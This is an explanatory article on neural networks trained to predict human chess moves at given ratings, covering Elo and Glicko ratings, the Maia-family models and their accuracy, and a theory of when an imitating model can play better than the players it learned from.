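# Chess models trained on human games, and whether they hold more skill than the players they learned from

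## Chess ratings, recorded games and move prediction

Human-move models are neural networks that predict which move a person will make in a chess position. Developers train them on records of games between people, and a prediction is correct if it matches the move the person played, even if that move was bad. The models can also play chess by making the moves they predict. Most chess programs instead look for the move most likely to win, and the best of them have outplayed every human since about 2005.

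Can a model trained only to copy players of a certain strength play better than they do, and if so, by how much? Maia is a set of models from 2020 that predict human moves. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reported that each version plays above the rating range of its training games, and likened it to a committee whose members' individual mistakes average out.

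Whether a model holds more skill than the players it learned from is easier to settle in chess than a similar question would be in medicine or law, because chess has an agreed number for each player's skill. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose the game for that reason and two others. Programs already play it better than any human, so the machine's playing strength does not limit the research, and online sites store every move with the position in which it was made.

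### The rating scale

A rating is a number for playing strength, computed from results. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known system for the United States Chess Federation, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Its principle, as Elo (1978) wrote in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, is that a difference between two ratings converts into a scoring probability, and a scoring percentage converts back into a difference. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by D points has an expected score per game of

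E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score E of 0.5. For a player rated 200 points higher than the opponent, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For a player rated 400 points higher, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

An expected score of 0.76 includes half a point for each draw, so the chance of winning is lower than 76%. In FIDE's records, players rated about 2500 playing White against opponents rated about 2300 won 69.3% of their games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for an average score of 0.78 (Milvang, 2024, *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*). The extra 0.02 fits the advantage of moving first, which Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, put at about 35 rating points.

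After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets how fast the rating adjusts. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400. A newcomer who beats an equally rated opponent therefore gains 20 points.

Researchers can rate a program by having it play opponents of known rating and solving the formula for the rating difference, D = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)), where E is the program's average score. A program that scores 64% against players rated 1500 has a rating of about 1600. Over 100 evenly matched games without draws, the standard error of the score is 0.05, or about 35 rating points, so a measured lead of 50 points is weak evidence that the program is stronger.

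The formula is a decent approximation. Berg tested it on about 2.1 million tournament games between players rated 2000 or higher and found it largely accurate, except that underdogs did somewhat better than predicted. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, favourites did better than predicted. Ratings based on lopsided pairings, or on games between programs, deserve some extra doubt.

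The formula for expected scores uses only the difference between two players' ratings. If an organisation added 500 points to every player's rating, every prediction would stay the same, so a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players who produced it. On 1 March 2024 FIDE compressed its scale by replacing each rating between 1000 and 2000 with 0.6 times the old value plus 800, so a player rated 1000 moved to 1400 with no change in skill. Low ratings had been falling for years, and Milvang had found that the results of 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's official table of expected scores.

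### The Lichess archive

Most research on human-move models draws on Lichess, a free, open-source chess site. Lichess publishes its rated games for download, and by June 2026 the archive held 7,949,495,674 games of standard chess, going back to January 2013. Each record lists the moves, the result, the time limit and both players' ratings. Records since April 2017 also include the clock time at each move. Researchers can select only the games of players rated 1100 to 1199 and still have millions.

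Lichess rates its players with a version of Glicko-2, a successor to Elo's system. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, objected that Elo's method treats every rating as equally precise, however many games it is based on. Glicko-2 stores a measure of uncertainty, called the rating deviation, with each rating and increases it when a player's results become erratic. A player with a rating of 1850 and a deviation of 50 has, with 95% confidence, a true strength between 1750 and 1950. Lichess departs from the published method by updating ratings after every game instead of in batches, according to the blog post *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*.

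McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported a mean rating on Lichess of 1525 in 2020, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. The middle of the scale is partly a convention, since every newcomer starts at 1500 and, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, the median stays close to that figure. New players are rated about 1500 whatever their strength until their results move the rating, so a training set of "1500-rated" games contains some by people who are much better or much worse.

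Lichess ratings are often higher than FIDE or Chess.com ratings, and Lichess warns against comparing them directly because the rating systems and the players differ. Lichess also gives each player separate ratings for bullet (one minute per player), blitz (three to eight minutes), rapid (eight to fifteen) and classical games. A statement that a model "plays at 1600" is therefore incomplete without the site and the speed of play. A model rated 1600 in Lichess blitz may be weaker than a club player rated 1600 by FIDE.

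### Stockfish as a yardstick

Ratings are based on the results of whole games. To judge a single move, researchers use Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any person. Like most chess engines, it searches ahead through possible moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best answers. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate on the human scale, because a match of any practical length would contain too few draws to measure the gap. At a gap of 1,200 points, for example, the Elo formula predicts that the weaker side will get about one draw in 500 games.

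The program expresses its evaluation in centipawns, originally hundredths of the value of a pawn. The developers have since redefined the unit, and an advantage of 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine. For games between people that figure is of little use, and researchers convert centipawns into human winning chances. Lichess does so with a curve fitted to games among players rated about 2300:

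Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

The curve that converts centipawns to win percentage is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Giving away 300 centipawns in a level position lowers a player's win percentage from 50% to about 25%, but giving away the same 300 when ahead by 1,000 lowers it only from 97.5% to 93%.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made their own conversion from evaluations to winning chances by counting how often players won from positions with each evaluation. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the mover's winning chances by 10 percentage points or more. On the Lichess curve, a 10-point drop corresponds to losing about 110 centipawns from a level position, or about 470 when the player is 1,000 centipawns ahead.

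The conversion from a Stockfish evaluation to a chance of winning depends on whose games it was based on. A lead that a 2300-rated player nearly always converts into a win may be worth much less between beginners. Stockfish's evaluation also doesn't measure how hard a good move is to find. Of two equally large blunders, one may be a trap that catches most players at a given level and the other a slip that hardly anyone else would make. This difference strongly affects which errors a model trained to copy human moves will reproduce.

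### Predicting the next move

A human-move model takes a chess position, sometimes with the preceding moves, and returns a probability for each legal move. Many models also take a rating condition, a player rating that sets the skill level of the players whose moves the model should predict. In training, the training program gives the model a position from a real game and computes a loss from p, the probability the model gave to the move the person played. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over millions of positions. The loss does not depend on who won the game or what Stockfish would have played.

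Suppose that many players reach the same position, and that 50% of them play move A, 30% play move B and 20% play move C. If the model gives the moves these probabilities, its average loss (with natural logarithms) is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 1.03. If it instead gives 90% to A and 5% to each of the others, its average loss rises to about 1.55, even though A is the most common move.

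This holds in general. Write q(m) for the share of players who choose move m and p(m) for the model's probability. The average loss is −Σ q(m) log p(m), and it splits into two parts:

−Σ q(m) log q(m) + Σ q(m) log(q(m)/p(m))

The left-hand part measures how much the players' moves vary, and the model cannot change it. The right-hand part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q for every move and positive otherwise. The ideal predictor therefore gives each move, including blunders, the probability with which the players make it.

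The mixture of moves a model predicts depends on the information it has about the player. If half the people who reach a position are strong and find a winning capture 90% of the time, while the other half find it 30% of the time, an ideal predictor that isn't given ratings assigns the capture a 60% probability. Given ratings that separate the two groups, it assigns 90% for the strong players and 30% for the others.

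A real network only approximates this ideal. Most chess positions outside the opening occur just once, so the network cannot tabulate what people did. It has to generalize from other positions, and its play may therefore be worse or better than the players' mixture.

A model that gives probabilities still needs a rule for choosing a move, and the usual one has a setting called temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

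p_T(m) = p(m)^(1/T) / Σ p(m′)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all legal moves m′. At T = 1 nothing changes, and the moves in the example keep their 50%, 30% and 20%. At T = 0.5 they get 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. At T = 0.1 move A gets 99.4%. As T approaches zero the program always picks the most probable move, which is called greedy play.

The same network can thus play differently at different temperatures. At T = 1, an ideal predictor plays as if each move were chosen by a new player, drawn at random from those who reach such a position, so its average error in each position matches theirs. Greedy play works more like a majority vote, and it does better only where the most popular move is also a good one.

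### Three ways to be stronger than the training data

A chess model can be better than the players it learned from in three senses: it can be stronger than the typical training player, stronger than the rating it is conditioned on, or stronger than the best training player. The evidence for each is different. Suppose a model is trained on Lichess blitz games by players rated 1000 to 1500, with an average of 1250. When its rating condition is set to 1100, it performs at 1300 in blitz games against people on Lichess. It is then stronger than the typical training player and 200 points above its rating condition, but weaker than the best training player, who is rated 1500.

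The comparisons can also give different results in other ways. If users raise the rating condition to 1500 and the model then performs at 1400, it beats the typical training player by a wider margin than before but falls short of its condition. A model that exceeds its rating condition may only be following that setting loosely and drawing on stronger players in its training data.

A model has surpassed every player it learned from only if it beats the best of them, which is the hardest of the three results to establish. A training set capped at a rating of 1500 can include players whose true strength is higher. With a rating deviation of 50, some players rated 1500 have a true strength of 1600, and newcomers' ratings may be further off. The model's own rating also has an error, so a lead of a few dozen points over the cap is weak evidence that the model is stronger than the best training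 player.

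## Models that predict the moves of players at a given rating

### Weakened engines

Until 2020, the usual way to make a computer opponent for an average player was to weaken a strong engine. Lichess, for example, offered eight levels of Stockfish, each limited in how far ahead it could search. An engine with a short enough search loses about as often as a beginner, but it may not make the same moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether it does.

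"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" (2020) uses nine test sets of Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each set comes from 10,000 games in which both players were in the band. The sets leave out moves made with under 30 seconds left. They also leave out the first ten ply of each game (a ply is one move by one player), because many players know opening moves by heart. About 500,000 positions per set remain. A program's move-matching accuracy is the share of these positions in which its preferred move is the one the person played.

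Stockfish, limited to search depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The highest match rates were 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the depth-15 version matched 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than 1100-rated players. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, though it plays far better than they do, so the depth limit did not work as a skill setting. CSSLab, the University of Toronto lab behind Maia, described the weakened versions as ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

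Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network that learns chess by playing against itself. Copies saved early in training are weaker than later ones, which gives another way to weaken an engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight copies. The best matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but like Stockfish, Leela did not match one skill level distinctly better than others. One mid-strength copy matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

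### Maia

Maia keeps the general design of Leela's network but trains it on different data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected 12 million Lichess games for each of the nine rating bands and trained a separate network on each collection. They removed the fastest games and, from the remaining games, every move made after either player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds. They set aside the games of December 2019 for testing.

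Each network takes the current position and the 12 ply that led to it. It outputs a probability for every move and a forecast of who will win, and it is trained on both, with cross-entropy as the loss for the moves. Training ran for 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions each, or about 410 million positions per network. To predict a move, the program runs the network once and takes the most probable legal move, without search.

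The researchers deliberately left out search. Adding even a small search of ten simulated continuations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search favours moves that hold up against good replies, and players at these levels often overlook such moves. Including the 12 preceding ply raised accuracy by about 3 points. Under the rules of chess, these ply have almost no bearing on which move is best, but they carry information about the player's plans and habits.

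The Maia networks matched human moves far more often than the engines. Each network was most accurate on players rated near its training band, with peak accuracy ranging from 50.8% for the network trained on 1100-rated players to 52.9% for the one trained on 1900-rated players. The lowest Maia score was 46%, for the 1900 network tested on 1100-rated players, which equalled the best result of any engine on any band.

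Most Maia networks were best at predicting the moves of players rated slightly above their training band. The 1100 network did best on 1200-rated players, and the 1500 network on 1700-rated ones. This fits the finding that each Maia plays above the rating of its training games, but it could also be because stronger players' moves are generally easier to predict, which would shift every network's peak accuracy toward higher ratings.

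### Predictable mistakes

The peaks also show that players at different ratings differ in more than how often they blunder at random. As CSSLab pointed out, it could have turned out that players of every rating favour the same good moves, and that weaker players only miss them at random more often. Suppose a weak player finds the good move 60% of the time and a stronger player 80% of the time, and both otherwise pick any legal move at random. The good move is then the most probable one for both, so a network trained on either player would predict the same moves, and the 1900 network would match 1100-rated players as well as the 1100 network would.

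The network trained on games by 1100-rated players matched over 50% of those players' moves, while the network trained on 1900-rated players matched 46%. These two networks chose the same move in only 65% of positions, while networks trained 200 points apart agreed in 77–79%. Two networks trained on the same games would also disagree sometimes, but this would not explain why each network predicts best near the rating it was trained on. Players at different levels must therefore differ in which moves they prefer, as well as in how often they slip.

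Some of the moves that players at a given rating prefer are mistakes. Maia predicted human moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. According to CSSLab, when a player made a blatant blunder such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. A typical position has about 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right about 5% of the time at most. Maia still missed most of these blunders. Weak play includes errors that most players of a level make in the same position, which can be predicted from the position and the rating, and errors that differ from player to player, which mostly cannot.

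McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained networks to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, without predicting the move itself. They used 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and tested the networks on an equal mix, where guessing scores 50%. The best network scored 67.7% when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation. The move-prediction networks did much worse at this task.

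In another test, the researchers took positions that had occurred more than ten times and predicted whether over 10% of the players who faced each one had blundered. Accuracy rose to 76.9%. Grouping many players removes some of the individual variation, so one would expect this result if some positions are traps for people in general.

### Ways of giving a network the rating

Each of Maia's nine networks learns only from its own rating band, so the predictions can change erratically from one level to the next. In the same position, Maia might predict a good move for 1300-rated players, a terrible one for 1400-rated players and the good one again at 1500. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the rating as an input. The probability of the correct move rose at every step up in rating in about 27% of positions for Maia-2, compared with about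 1% for Maia.

Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each band (*Playing Dumb* (2026) gives a short description). One part of the network turns the board into a set of feature maps, each of which records some pattern across the 64 squares. Attention layers then combine these maps. An attention layer computes a query and a key for each map, compares every query with every key, and gives more weight to the maps whose keys match. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

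Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W*

Here Q is the query computed from the board, e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W* is a matrix learned in training. The network therefore weighs the features of the same board differently at 1100 and at 1900. Changing the player's own rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%.

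Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games. On Maia's test games it predicted the human move 53.3% of the time, averaged across three skill groups, against 51.4% for the best single Maia. A version trained only on Maia's data reached 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the design rather than the extra data. Maia-2 also assigned better probabilities to moves, with a perplexity of 4.07 against 4.67 for the best Maia. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

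A network like Maia-2 uses the same weights at every rating setting, so whatever it learned from players above 2000 is still stored in it when the rating is set to 1100. *Playing Dumb* examines what such a network represents at low rating settings.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that treats a chess game as text. Each of the 1,968 possible moves is a token, the unit that a language model reads and writes, and Allie learned to predict the next token from all the moves so far. It has 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its training started from the weights of GPT-2, an ordinary language model, and used 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022.

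Two tokens at the start of each game represent the players' ratings. Learning a separate token for every rating would leave few games for each, and the network would have no way of telling that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one token for a weak player, fixed at 500, and one for a strong player, fixed at 3000. It mixes them for a player rated k:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

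For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.6, so the token is 60% weak and 40% strong. The token changes linearly with rating, but the later layers can still make play change unevenly as the rating rises.

Allie also predicts how long players think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the times people took. It treats resignation as a possible move, and in positions where the human player resigned, Allie did so 86% of the time.

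Maia-3 also represents a rating by mixing a weak and a strong embedding, with the end points at 0 and 5000. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) changed how the network represents the board. Each of the 64 squares is a token that records which piece stands there now and which stood there in the seven previous positions, along with the embeddings of both players' ratings. The attention layers add a learned term that depends on the position and reflects how pieces move, so a rook's square can be linked strongly to the squares along its row and column. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves with 79 million parameters, and a version with 5 million matched 55.4%. Allie matched 55.7% with 355 million. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers a model that can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

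*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) describes a model that takes a prompt in ordinary language, such as a request to play like a club player with a certain opening. Siu and Istead started from a Leela network trained for strong play, kept its weights fixed, and trained added layers that adjust its output according to the prompt. On 25,000 positions with varied prompts, UniMaia matched 55.9% of moves and Allie matched 53.9%. On Allie's own blitz games, Allie matched 56.4% and UniMaia 55.5% (these figures include opening moves). When the prompt named a rating far below those in the training games, UniMaia's play drifted back toward stronger moves. Siu and Istead think the fixed Leela network is the likely reason.

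*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) returns to separate networks, with one small model for each of 14 rating bands. The inputs include the last 12 ply and the player's remaining time. Johnson trained the network for players rated 1800 to 1900 from scratch, then copied it and trained each copy briefly on one of the other 13 bands, including the one for players below 1000. On 4.8 million blitz positions from April 2026, ChessMimic matched 56.2% of moves and Maia-2 matched 52.6%. Maia-2's accuracy stopped improving at ratings around 1900 to 2000, probably in part because it puts everyone above 2000 in one band, although Johnson does not attribute the gap to a single cause.

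Accuracy depends on the test positions, so only figures from the same positions are comparable. The table uses the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues selected from 2022 games.

| Model | How the rating enters | What the network receives | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | Separate network per band | Board and 12 previous ply | 92 million in nine networks | 51.6% |
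| Maia-2 (2024) | Learned embedding for each of 11 bands | Current board | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | Mix of a weak and a strong token | All moves so far | 355 million | 55.7% |
| ChessMimic (2026) | Separate network per band | Board, 12 previous ply, clock | 9 million per band | 56.2%, on 96% of the positions |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Mix of a weak and a strong embedding | Squares now and in seven earlier positions | 79 million | 57.1% |

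GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not build for chess, scored 53.7% on these positions, ahead of Maia-2.

### Why accuracy stops well short of 100%

Six years of work raised accuracy on these positions by about 5.5 percentage points, but the best model still predicts more than four moves in ten incorrectly. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable because players choose different moves in the same position. When they split 50%, 30% and 20% among three moves, as in the earlier example, even the best prediction is wrong half the time. The highest accuracy a model can reach is the average, over all positions, of the share of players who choose the most popular move.

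Johnson's data give a rough estimate of this ceiling. Some positions, mostly from openings and endgames, came up more than 1,000 times in the training games with the same 12 preceding moves, and Johnson recorded how often players in each rating band chose each move. These made up about 3.2% of the test positions, or some 150,000. Always choosing the most popular recorded move matched the players' moves 52.4% of the time. With over 1,000 observations, the most popular move is seldom in doubt, so 52.4% is close to the limit for a predictor that is given only the position, the recent moves and the rating band. ChessMimic's network scored 53.0% on these positions despite skipping them in training, perhaps because it also uses the clock and the exact rating. The ceiling may be different in the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat.

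One reason for the ceiling is that players with the same rating have different habits. The network in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) identified players from their games with 92.5% accuracy among 522 players rated 1900 to 1999. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on one player's games raises Maia's accuracy on that player by 4 to 5 percentage points, but takes at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang et al., 2026) cuts the requirement to 20 games by starting from similar players. Another reason is that a player may choose a different move when the same position comes up again.

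The ceiling on prediction accuracy is also lower for weak players. Monroe and colleagues argue that low-rated play is simple enough to model but inconsistent, while strong play is more consistent but harder to model. If so, a bigger network should help mainly with strong players, and Johnson's comparison of three sizes of Maia-3 is consistent with that. Going from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for players below 1000, to 51.4%, and by 2.7 points for players above 2200, to 61.9%.

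Models can predict moves more accurately when they have more information about the player or the situation. Giving the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 the seven previous positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings, but going back 31 positions brought no further improvement. *Otter* (2026), which presents a model conditioned on time and game history, argues that a player who has just blundered thinks differently from one who is slowly building an advantage, and that a model given only the position cannot distinguish the two.

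### Matching moves and matching strength

A model can match many of a player's moves and still be much stronger or weaker than that player. Leela's strongest version matched 46% of the moves of 1900-rated players, compared with 52.9% for Maia's 1900 network, even though that version of Leela plays far better than anyone rated 1900.

Accuracy counts every mismatch with the human's move equally, but some mismatches affect the result of a game much more than others. A model that picks a different but equally good move has lower accuracy but is no weaker. If it leaves its queen to be captured once in every 40 moves, its accuracy falls by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it loses most of its games. Allie without search matched more human moves than Maia, yet it performed at a rating of only about 2136 against people rated about 2500.

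Accuracy also measures only how often a network's most probable move matches the human's, and a program that draws moves at temperature 1 matches less often. In Siu and Istead's tests, Allie's most probable move matched the human's 56.4% of the time, but Allie gave the human's move an average probability of 44.1%, which is how often a move drawn at random from its predictions would match. The temperature can change the network's play without changing its accuracy, because the most probable move stays the same.

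Johnson had ChessMimic's networks for different rating bands play each other to check whether they differ in strength. In a 1,000-game match, the network for 2000-rated players came out about 650 rating points ahead of the one for 1200-rated players. That is less than the 800 points between the bands, though a rating difference estimated from such a lopsided match between programs is only approximate.

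The clock is another source of mismatch. In Johnson's sample, people gave away 200 centipawns or more on 15.0% of moves made with under five seconds left, and on 8.5% of moves made with over two minutes left. A model that doesn't take the clock as an input predicts the same move for a given position however much time is left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares a model that takes the clock with one that does not, over 329,000 positions. When players were critically short of time, the model without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns per move less than they did, so it was too strong. The model with the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of the human figure. It also blundered as often as people did on positions from actual time scrambles, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0% when the researchers set the clock to a comfortable time for the same positions.

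Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 were trained on human games with the moves from time scrambles removed. The players' ratings, however, depend on whole games, including blunders made in the last few seconds. A network trained only on the calmer moves may therefore play fast games somewhat better than the people it copies, even if it predicts those moves perfectly.

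## Why the most probable move can be stronger than the typical player

A network may also be stronger than the people it copies because of how it picks moves. Anderson and colleagues used this idea to explain why each version of Maia plays above its training band, comparing the model to a committee.

### How strong the committee is

Three of the Maia networks play on Lichess through bot accounts, which the site provides for programs. One of these bots, maia1, runs the network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1199. On 29 May 2024 Lichess rated it 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical games. Its ratings drift from week to week. It was rated 1510 in rapid on 9 May, 1605 in classical on 20 May and 1402 in blitz on 1 June. All of these figures are well above 1199. Taken at face value, a rapid rating of 1513 means that maia1 would score about 89% against a player rated 1150,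 the middle of its training range.

The advantage shrinks as the training players get stronger, and it disappears at the highest training level. On 3 June 2024, Lichess gave maia5, a bot trained on 1500-rated players, a rapid rating of 1662. The page for maia9, trained on 1900-rated players, showed ratings between 1751 and 1761 on 20 May.

| Bot | Ratings of the training players | Rapid rating, May–June 2024 | Compared with the middle of the band |
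|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1510–1513 | about 360 higher |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 | about 110 higher |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751–1761 | about 190 lower |

So the claim that every Maia plays above its band did not hold for maia9 in 2024.

A bot's rating is only a rough guide to its strength. Several of maia1's opponents on those pages had provisional ratings, so their strength was uncertain. People may also play differently against a program, for example by repeating a line that beat it before. One leaderboard for Lichess bots excludes the owners of accounts that "farm" weaker opponents, which suggests that choosing easy opponents can inflate a bot's rating. The training games date from before 2020, and the pool of players may have changed since.

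The bots may not always play their most probable move. In two games on maia1's page of 29 May, the opponents opened with the same three moves, but maia1 answered the third move differently. A network that always played its most probable move would have given the same answer in both games.

Puzzle results don't depend on who chooses to play the bots. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 gave three Maia networks 20,552 puzzles, each attempted by people at least 20,000 times. When a network had to find every move of the solution, the performance ratings were 1336 for the 1100 network, 1362 for the 1500 network and 1363 for the 1900 network. Counting only the first move raised them to 1411, 1434 and 1435. In most positions the networks chose the same move, right or wrong.

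Puzzle ratings form a separate scale, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the networks would play in games. But three networks trained on players whose ratings spanned 800 points solved puzzles almost equally well. One possible reason is that a network without search cannot fully copy strong players, who calculate several moves ahead. Averaging would then help the networks trained on weak players, while the lack of search would hold back those trained on strong ones.

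Most Maia networks best match players slightly stronger than those they learned from, but this is weaker evidence for the committee, since stronger players may just be more predictable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that their models tended to match good moves more often than bad ones. The models also did better when the best move was far better than the second best, since a lone good move is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. Suppose that 50% of 1100-rated players and 55% of 1200-rated players find the best move in some position. A network that predicts this move matches the 1200-rated players more often, whichever group it learned from.

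### Averages and votes

The idea of averaging out mistakes is easiest to justify for answers that are numbers. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, listed the removal of noise as one way for an imitator to do better than people. If three people guess that a hill is 80, 100 and 150 metres high, and its true height is 100 metres, their average guess of 110 is off by 10 metres. The individual guesses are off by about 23 metres on average. In general, for a true value a, answers a_i and their average ā,

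(ā − a)² = (1/n) Σ (a_i − a)² − (1/n) Σ (a_i − ā)²

The left side is the squared error of the average answer. The right side is the average squared error of the individual answers minus the spread of those answers. The average answer therefore has a smaller squared error than the typical answer whenever people disagree, even if they all err in the same direction. It may still be worse than the best answer, and in the example one person guessed the height exactly. The formula guarantees only what Cunningham calls "weak" superhuman performance, which requires a computer to beat the average person's error.

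Chess moves cannot be averaged. Greedy play instead picks the most probable move, even if its probability is far below half. This amounts to a vote, which lacks the guarantee that averages have, so the most popular move can be much better or much worse than the typical player's choice.

### When the vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose 40% of the players who reach a position find the best move, and the rest make six different mistakes, each chosen by 10%. A model that has learned these shares and samples its moves at temperature 1 errs 60% of the time, as the players do. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each share and rescales, so the best move gets 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. Greedy play, which picks the most probable move, always plays the best move in this position.

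Now suppose the position contains a trap: 55% of players make the same tempting mistake, and the other 45% play the move that avoids it. At temperature 0.5, the model plays the correct move only about 40% of the time, less often than the players do, and with greedy play it always makes the mistake.

Greedy play, which always picks the most probable move, can fail even where most players do well. Suppose four equally good moves get 15% each and one mistake gets 40%. Six players in ten choose a good move, but greedy play picks the mistake because each good move is less common.

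| Position | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 40%, six mistakes 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Good move 45%, one trap 55% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| Four good moves 15% each, one trap 40% | 60% | 36% | 0% |

(The figures give the chance that the model plays a good move.)

Whether the vote helps depends on how much the players' errors overlap. Greedy play avoids errors that differ from player to player, like the six scattered mistakes, but always makes the errors that most players share, like the trap. If difficult positions were all like the first two rows of the table, and every mistake were equally serious, greedy play would make fewer mistakes than the players as long as traps made up less than about 57% of those positions.

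A modest drop in the error rate per move can make a large difference over a whole game. A player who makes a losing mistake on 3% of moves has about a 70% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. If the vote cuts this rate to 1%, the chance falls to about 33%.

Always choosing the most probable move can make play steadier than that of the weak players the model learned from, but it misses good moves that hardly any of them play. If 2% of players see a winning sacrifice and 50% make a sound but ordinary developing move, the model plays the developing move every time.

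### The theory of transcendence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when such a vote can beat every one of the voters. (Edwin Zhang, the lead author, did not work on Allie.) They imagine k sources, which they call experts regardless of skill. In chess, an expert is a single player. Inputs x, such as chess positions, come from one distribution, and for each input an expert picked uniformly at random supplies the answer. Expert i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x), so the training data follow the mixture

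f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

An ideal learner with unlimited data and a cross-entropy loss reproduces this mixture exactly. A reward grades each answer, for instance by the chance of winning after the move, and R(f) is the average reward of an expert or model f over a set of test inputs. Writing f̂ for the learned model, Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as

R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

where the maximum runs over all the experts. The model has to beat the best expert on average, though it may do worse than some experts on many individual inputs.

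**Proposition 1: a model that samples at temperature 1 never transcends.** The proof takes one line. Rewards are averages, so the reward of a mixture is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

The average of several scores cannot exceed the highest of them. If three players score 40, 50 and 60, a model that averages them scores 50, so any gain over the best player must come from changing how the model picks its moves. Beating the best player takes a larger gain when the players' skill varies more. The average player is close to the best in one of Maia's 100-point rating bands, but further below the best in a group with a wide range of ratings.

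**Proposition 2.** Greedy play beats the best expert if and only if the model transcends at some temperature below 1 and at every lower one. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's probabilities and average reward approach those of greedy play. If greedy play is better than the best expert, the model must therefore be better too at every low enough temperature. The converse holds because greedy play is the case of zero temperature.

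The proposition doesn't determine whether greedy play beats the best expert, and a moderate temperature can still succeed when greedy play fails. Suppose all players have the same habits, with scattered mistakes in 40% of positions, as in the first row of the table, and the 55% trap in the other 60%. The players choose well 43% of the time and greedy play only 40%. At temperature 0.5 the model chooses well about 53% of the time, because it gains more in the positions with scattered mistakes than it loses in the traps.

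There is an oddity in the way Zhang and colleagues write temperature. They define the probability of answer y at temperature τ as

exp(q_y/τ) / Σ exp(q_y′/τ)

where q_y is the model's probability for y. The usual formula has the logarithm of the probability in place of q_y, which gives the rule of raising each probability to the power 1/T. At temperature 1 the usual formula returns the model's own distribution, but theirs does not. Suppose a position has 20 legal moves, three of which get 50%, 30% and 20% while the other 17 get nothing. Under their formula at τ = 1, the favourite gets only about 8%, and moves that nobody plays get about 80% between them.

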